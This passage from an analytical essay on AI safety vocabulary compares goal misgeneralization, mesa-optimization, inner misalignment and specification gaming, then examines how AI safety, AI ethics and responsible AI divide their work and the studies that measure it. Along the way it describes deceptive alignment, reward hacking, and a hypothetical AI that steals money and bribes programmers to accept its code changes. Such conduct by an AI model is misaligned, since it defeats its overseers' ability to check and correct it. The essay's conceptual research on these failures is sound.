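In another example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its penalties. This is more worrying than CoinRun because nobody designed the training to produce the failure.

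Mesa-optimization can occur without goal misgeneralization, so Shah and colleagues' description of it as "a type of goal misgeneralization", in which the model runs a search with an explicit objective, is wrong as it stands. If the agent in the maze searches through possible routes and scores them by O_base, it is a mesa-optimizer, but it goes to the blue door and its goal has not misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues add that a mesa-optimizer with the correct objective could still cause harm by pursuing it in ways nobody wanted, as when a prediction system makes its own forecasts come true.

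A mesa-optimizer can be a case of goal misgeneralization only if it is misaligned, and even a misaligned one may not qualify yet. One that pursues red things but has only been in mazes with red doors already has the wrong objective, but it has not yet failed. Mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization therefore overlap only partially.

Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment" in the broad sense, interchangeably with "goal misgeneralization". In that sense the two terms cover the same cases, so treating them as separate problems would be a jangle fallacy.

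### The key-seeking network at three levels

Suppose Barnett's network follows the wall until it sees a key, then moves toward the key. It trained in mazes with few keys and now plays in mazes with many, so it wastes time on keys it cannot use.

At level 1, the network has generalized badly. At level 2, saying that it is "after keys" predicts its moves well. If a little tuning would teach it to concentrate on chests, this is goal misgeneralization, and inner misalignment in the broad sense. At level 3, the network is not inner misaligned, because it compares no plans and so is not a mesa-optimizer and has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned. Someone using Hubinger's narrow definition and someone using Shah's would disagree about whether the network is inner misaligned while agreeing about everything it does.

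They might still try different remedies. Someone who expects a mesa-optimizer may look for the mesa-objective in the network's weights and check whether it is the right one. Shah warned in the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that this would probably not work for risky systems that are not pure mesa-optimizers. The key-seeking network has no explicit objective to find.

More varied training does not depend on what is inside the model. For this game, it means including mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classes levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly distinguishing, because an agent that values keys for their own sake will make long detours there. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, that agent's behaviour looks almost right. This approach is difficult because developers have to anticipate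 which differences will matter. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person to decide when the models' outputs differ.

There are still good reasons to look for internal search. If the most dangerous models do search, researchers may be able to separate the objective from the rest of the model, as one participant in the 2019 discussion hoped. Another compared three prisoners: one thinks of nothing but escape, one would leave only through an open door, and one spends an hour a day planning a breakout. The third is almost as hard to hold as the first. Similarly, a small amount of search could make a model dangerous even if it runs mostly on rules of thumb.

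Varied training may also fail against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective during training only as a means to some other end. Such a model could behave well in every training maze. Shah and colleagues think inspecting a model's internal computation would be particularly helpful here, because the computation might contain knowledge that the model's behaviour is not what the developers intended.

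### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

Shah and colleagues separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralization using a scheme from Ortega and co-authors with three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they actually specify, such as a reward function, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the literal specification of a task but not its purpose. This comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

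An agent's score under its reward function often shows which gap is responsible. The boat that circled in a lagoon scored very well, while the agent that ran past the coin scored badly. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two problems.

This works when the reward function is code that anyone can run on a new situation, but it is harder when the reward comes from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If training contained few harmful questions, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for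 such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not decide whether the model's advice was a case of goal misgeneralization.

Even complete knowledge of what happened may not be enough to classify a failure. In one of their hypothetical stories, an AI system writes changes to computer programs, and programmers click a "merge" button to accept the good ones. Later the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge" on everything it writes. If the design objective was to get clicks, the system is doing extremely well, and the failure is specification gaming. If the objective was to write changes that programmers honestly judge to be useful, the system is doing badly, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. No bribes occurred in training, so we cannot tell from the training record which objective was the real one. Any reward the developers would have given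 for bribery also had no effect on the model, so it is an odd basis for classifying the failure.

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying failures by their main cause instead. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner if it was inductive biases. This avoids guessing what rewards would have been given, and it better matches the available remedies, since developers can correct bad rewards or add new situations to training. But slightly wrong rewards and poor generalization can combine to produce a failure, and then there may be no main cause.

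The answer also depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues count the simulator as part of it. If the training levels count too, the CoinRun designers wrote a bad specification when they put every coin in the same place. Shah and colleagues say instead that the feedback was correct but left the goal underspecified. Both descriptions are reasonable, and either one gives designers a reason to move some of the coins.

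### Does "misgeneralization" merge two problems?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people use "goal misgeneralization" for two problems that need different solutions. He imagines two AI systems that both tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One has learned to pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in a cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a mixture of drives, for things like energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour in training even though it never pursued happiness. It later spends most of its resources on satisfying those drives.

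To fix the system with the wrong concept, developers would have to make its concept match theirs even in extreme cases, whereas they would have to get the system with mixed drives to pursue one concept at all. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems but worse for the one with mixed drives. Primates that invented condoms had never had a concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have misgeneralized it.

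The point about concepts does not apply to Shah and colleagues' definition, which refers only to behaviour and requires no concept inside the model. But the definition puts both of Soares's systems in one category if their later behaviour is competent and fits some unintended goal. His examples show that failures in this category can have different causes, so developers cannot work out what to fix from a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization alone.

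### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Several recent publications distinguish goal misgeneralization from faulty rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates "goal misspecification", where the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy, from "goal misgeneralisation", where the model draws the wrong general lessons from its training data. It illustrates misgeneralization with CoinRun, and misspecification with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also lists reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization as separate sources of an incentive to deceive.

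*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the behavioural definition and examines whether researchers can predict the goal an agent will pursue from how it was trained. It compares more than 100 training pipelines, testing each on over 250 unfamiliar environments. This kind of study doesn't require researchers to decide whether the agents are mesa-optimizers.

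Other writers claim more than the original experiments support. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents CoinRun and the related games as the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", but running right had reliably led to the coin throughout training, so the agents' goals were not spontaneous in any strong sense.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites Shah and colleagues for the term "goal misgeneralization" but explains it as a mismatch between the training goal and the AI's "internal representation of its goal". This explanation assumes that the model represents a goal internally, which Shah and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition. The key-seeking network meets their behavioural definition, but under this explanation it would count only if researchers could find an internal representation of its goal.

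## AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI

People also use the terms AI safety, AI ethics and responsible AI to identify the community they belong to, but they don't use reward hacking or goal misgeneralization this way. This makes it harder to settle the boundaries between the three terms by looking at cases.

### What the labels cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, which they favour, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is biased hiring or an AI-assisted terrorist attack. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in systems such as aircraft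 and power stations.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but use a narrower definition in practice, limiting AI safety either to preventing catastrophe or to engineering. They object that both definitions leave out central work. The first excludes research on making current models harder to trick, which has no special connection to catastrophe, and the second excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power.

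Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has undergone concept creep, a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm. In AI it has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as a chatbot's effects on its users' mood. Death was always one of the engineers' main concerns, but Fearnley and Habli count extinction as new because "existential risk", as people in AI use the phrase, also covers humanity losing control over its own future.

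The AI safety researcher David Krueger gives the opposite history. According to Krueger, people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 and widened it to include problems like self-driving car crashes, partly to make their concern respectable. This diluted the name so much that some of them later began to say "AI existential safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety". The two histories are compatible, because Fearnley and Habli trace the word "safety" from engineering into AI, while Krueger traces the name of a community.

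AI ethics usually means work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate effects of AI on society (Roytburg and Miller, 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*). Some of this work addresses questions other than how to reduce harm, such as who may legitimately hold power, and justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed (Harding and Kirk-Giannini). So AI safety and AI ethics overlap only partly, even under the Safety Conception, where research on stopping a chatbot from stereotyping people belongs to both. The overlap is much smaller under the Catastrophic Conception.

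"Responsible AI" is usually an umbrella term. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses it for technical and social efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for the benefit of society. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) uses it to cover ethics, safety and risk. On this usage, AI safety is part of responsible AI. But Roytburg and Miller treat "responsible AI" as a sign that a paper belongs to ethics, and they use "alignment" as the umbrella term, while other writers use "alignment" for one part of AI safety. Someone who hears that a company has a responsible AI team therefore cannot tell from the name whether anyone on it works on keeping control of advanced systems.

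Governments change the labels too. The UK's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Under its old name, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, a view close to the Safety Conception.

### How separate are the fields?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the concerns of both fields together). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

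| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Confrontation: 32 papers |
| **High integration** | Coexistence: 72 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

The 95.4% includes many papers that do mention the other field. A passing citation gets an engagement score of only 2, and 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers referred to the other field but still counted as disengaged. There is also no baseline for comparison. Most papers in any field address a narrow problem and have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field's priorities, so it would help to know the figure for another pair of fields, such as image research and language research.

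The ratings are another weak point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the explanations convinced them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures partly measure how convincing the explanations were.

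Their check was also much more likely to catch papers wrongly counted as bridging the fields than bridging papers the model had missed. It covered all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, but only 100 of the other 3,364. If 1% of those 3,364 bridged the fields, there would be about 34 more bridging papers, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. Bridging papers are certainly rare, but the count of 59 is rough.

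Roytburg and Miller looked instead at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors by combining the scores of their papers.

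They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one group. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with such a sharp division. The figures for each field suggest an explanation. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

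277 / (277 + 100) = 0.735

214 / (214 + 100) = 0.682

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831.

The overall figure can be reproduced exactly using only two groups, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. Either way, 83.1% is a poor guide to how half of the regular authors work. The 51% is not very reliable either, since a single stray keyword can cause an author to be classified as mixed.

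Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each field, below the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random, but it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. A typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so the two communities are far from isolated from each other.

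Sorting by keyword can also separate papers on the same subject because they use different words. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "interpretability" and "explainability", while "transparency" on its own is on the ethics list. Two papers about why a program refused someone a loan could therefore end up in different fields if one used "explainability" and the other "transparency". Sorting by conference has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, usually a safety subject, as AI ethics because it appeared at AIES.

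An author's vocabulary and choice of venue reflect whom they read and hope to reach, so both studies have probably detected a real social division. But two separate communities can still work on the same problem, and the only way to tell whether these two do is to compare the problems they study.

### Shared problems and shared methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields by sorting the papers' subjects by hand, using titles and abstracts. Some problems belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers dealt with facial recognition, software that manages workers, unequal environmental harm and the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions. Safety papers dealt with mesa-optimization, reward tampering, collusion between AI agents and self-improving systems. Both fields worked on misleading benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, distribution shift, explaining what models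 do and finding out what people value.

Explainability and interpretability overlap enough to look like a jangle fallacy, but ethics and safety researchers also have separate interests in them. In loose usage the words are interchangeable, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat a lack of either as a single risk. Both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. However, ethics researchers often want explanations that give people recourse, meaning some way to respond to a decision. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, it may be enough to tell the applicant that earning £3,000 more would have changed the result. Safety researchers more often pursue mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation inside the model. A developer could map that whole computation without telling the applicant anything useful, and the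 applicant doesn't need to understand it to use the bank's explanation.

Both problems arise because nobody can simply read a large model's reasons from its code. They need different remedies because the applicant needs something to act on, while the developer needs to predict or change what the model does. Treating explainability and interpretability in general as two things is therefore a jangle fallacy, but recourse explanations and mechanistic interpretability are different tools, though they can help each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest using mechanistic interpretability for the kind of detailed audits that AI ethics researchers have asked for.

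Value elicitation and reward learning partly overlap. Eliciting values means finding out what people want or think is right. Reward learning means training a program to infer a reward function, usually from people's choices or their demonstrations of a task. A developer who asks people in many countries to compare a chatbot's answers, and trains a reward model on their choices, is doing both. A city council that surveys residents about facial recognition is only eliciting values. A developer who trains a reward model on preferences generated by another AI system is doing reward learning without eliciting values from people.

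Both respond to designers' inability to write down the true objective, but they can fail in different ways. Suppose 70 of 100 raters find a joke acceptable, and the other 30, who belong to the group it makes fun of, do not. A reward model that favours the joke has learned the majority's preference correctly, and thousands more ratings from the same population would not change the result. Better reward learning cannot settle whether the 30 should have a veto.

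The two fields meet most directly over reward modelling, and they also clash over it. It came up in 15 of the 59 bridging papers (25%) and 12 of the 32 confrontational ones (38%), compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explain that the bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow, while the confrontational ones doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. None of the 91 papers in these two groups dealt with robustness, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

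### Whose harm counts, and which risks come first

Researchers can share a method and still disagree about what to do with the result. Suppose a diagnostic program is right 95% of the time in the hospital where its developers trained it, but 90% of the time in a new one. An engineer might regard this as a moderate loss of reliability. But if nine tenths of the new patients still get 95% accuracy, the remaining tenth must be getting 45%:

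0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find roughly this difference in the literature on distribution shift, where safety papers mostly study the loss of performance and ethics papers study the effect on fairness.

The sharper dispute is over priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that marginalized people already suffer. They also describe an opposing "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to implement. Agreeing on terminology would not settle either argument.

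Johnson traces the division to different ideas of what an AI system is. In Johnson's view, safety researchers tend to be functionalists, who judge a system by its inputs and outputs, while ethics researchers tend to be constructivists, who see it as part of the society that builds and uses it. This account fits the heavy use of benchmarks in AI safety, but not mechanistic interpretability, which aims to look beyond inputs and outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers turned to interpretability because they thought watching a model's behaviour would not be enough.

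The disagreement may also be narrower than the public quarrels suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengaged group took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% endorsements with conditions, and only 1.4% rejections. They did not check these ratings against an independent judgment, and a paper can accept that one risk is real while arguing that another deserves the funding.

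### Should the fields merge?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms to appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophic harms, and they want AI companies to combine their ethics and safety teams. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they were trained on. Some catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democracy, would also be larger versions of harms that ethics researchers already study.

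Separate teams can also undo each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalized groups, and they recommend systematic research on how the two fields' safeguards interact. They also say that researchers who do not read each other may reinvent each other's concepts. This is plausible, but neither they nor Roytburg and Miller measured duplicated work. Doing so would require finding papers that solved the same problem without citing each other. A lack of co-authorship or discussion between the fields is only indirect evidence of duplication.

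Some people fear that work on catastrophes would lose out in a merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would get priority whenever it was the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it usually would not be. They compare a community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction with communities that add another restriction, so the first does better almost by definition. Real funders cannot measure expected harm reduction very well, and a separate field might protect work whose benefits are large but hard to demonstrate.

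Fearnley and Habli think that keeping some separation between the fields can also help to assign responsibility and fit methods to problems. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after a 2023 summit on AI safety that "safety" now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly pointed out that the US workplace safety agency deals with physical harm and is not also responsible for preventing discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging between the fields but accept that forcing a synthesis could weaken independent lines of inquiry.

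Each side also argues that the other's definition makes "safetywashing" easier, meaning that companies could look safer than they are. Fearnley and Habli warn that if safety is confused with other good properties, a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only future catastrophes, a company can talk about safety at length while resisting regulation. Both seem possible, and requiring the company to name the specific harm it claims to have reduced would help in either case.

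The safety and ethics communities can work together without merging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for joint work on shared problems, and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies could or should come together. As an example of such work, Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and treating groups fairly.

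### One list of risks for everyone

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the vocabulary without merging the fields. It gives "privacy" as an example of a jingle, since the word can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. A company could stop its model from leaking any personal details without doing anything about government surveillance.

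The AI Risk Repository began with a search for documents that classify AI risks. The search and early recommendations from experts produced 17,288 records, of which 43 met the criteria for inclusion, and later recommendations added 31 more. The researchers copied out all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these 74 documents. They then sorted the entries using two existing classifications, revising the categories until the entries fitted.

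The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It puts leaks of personal data under "privacy and security" and malicious surveillance under "malicious actors and misuse", which separates the two meanings of "privacy". It includes both discrimination and misaligned AI as domains, so a user does not have to decide which belongs to ethics and which to safety.

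Slattery and colleagues could sort 86% of the entries by cause and 87% by domain. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk, such as an entry that consisted only of "governance - regulation". The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way, so two companies could use the same categories and mean different things by them.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives about 770 categories from 43 frameworks in the first version, of August 2024, and more than 1,700 by December 2025. Many frameworks list the same risks in different words, and some entries are subcategories of others, so this increase does not mean that the number of known risks more than doubled. Slattery and colleagues at one point call the entries "1,725 distinct risks", but counting every name as a separate risk is the jangle fallacy that they set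 out to prevent.

The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is broad, covering misaligned behaviour that arises through either reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. The Causal Taxonomy does not separate them either. It classifies risks by who caused them, whether they were intended and when they arose, and none of these distinguishes a faulty reward from a correct reward that left the goal unclear. The shared heading is fine for a regulator checking that a company has considered misalignment at all, but a developer deciding whether to rewrite the reward or vary the training levels needs the two names.
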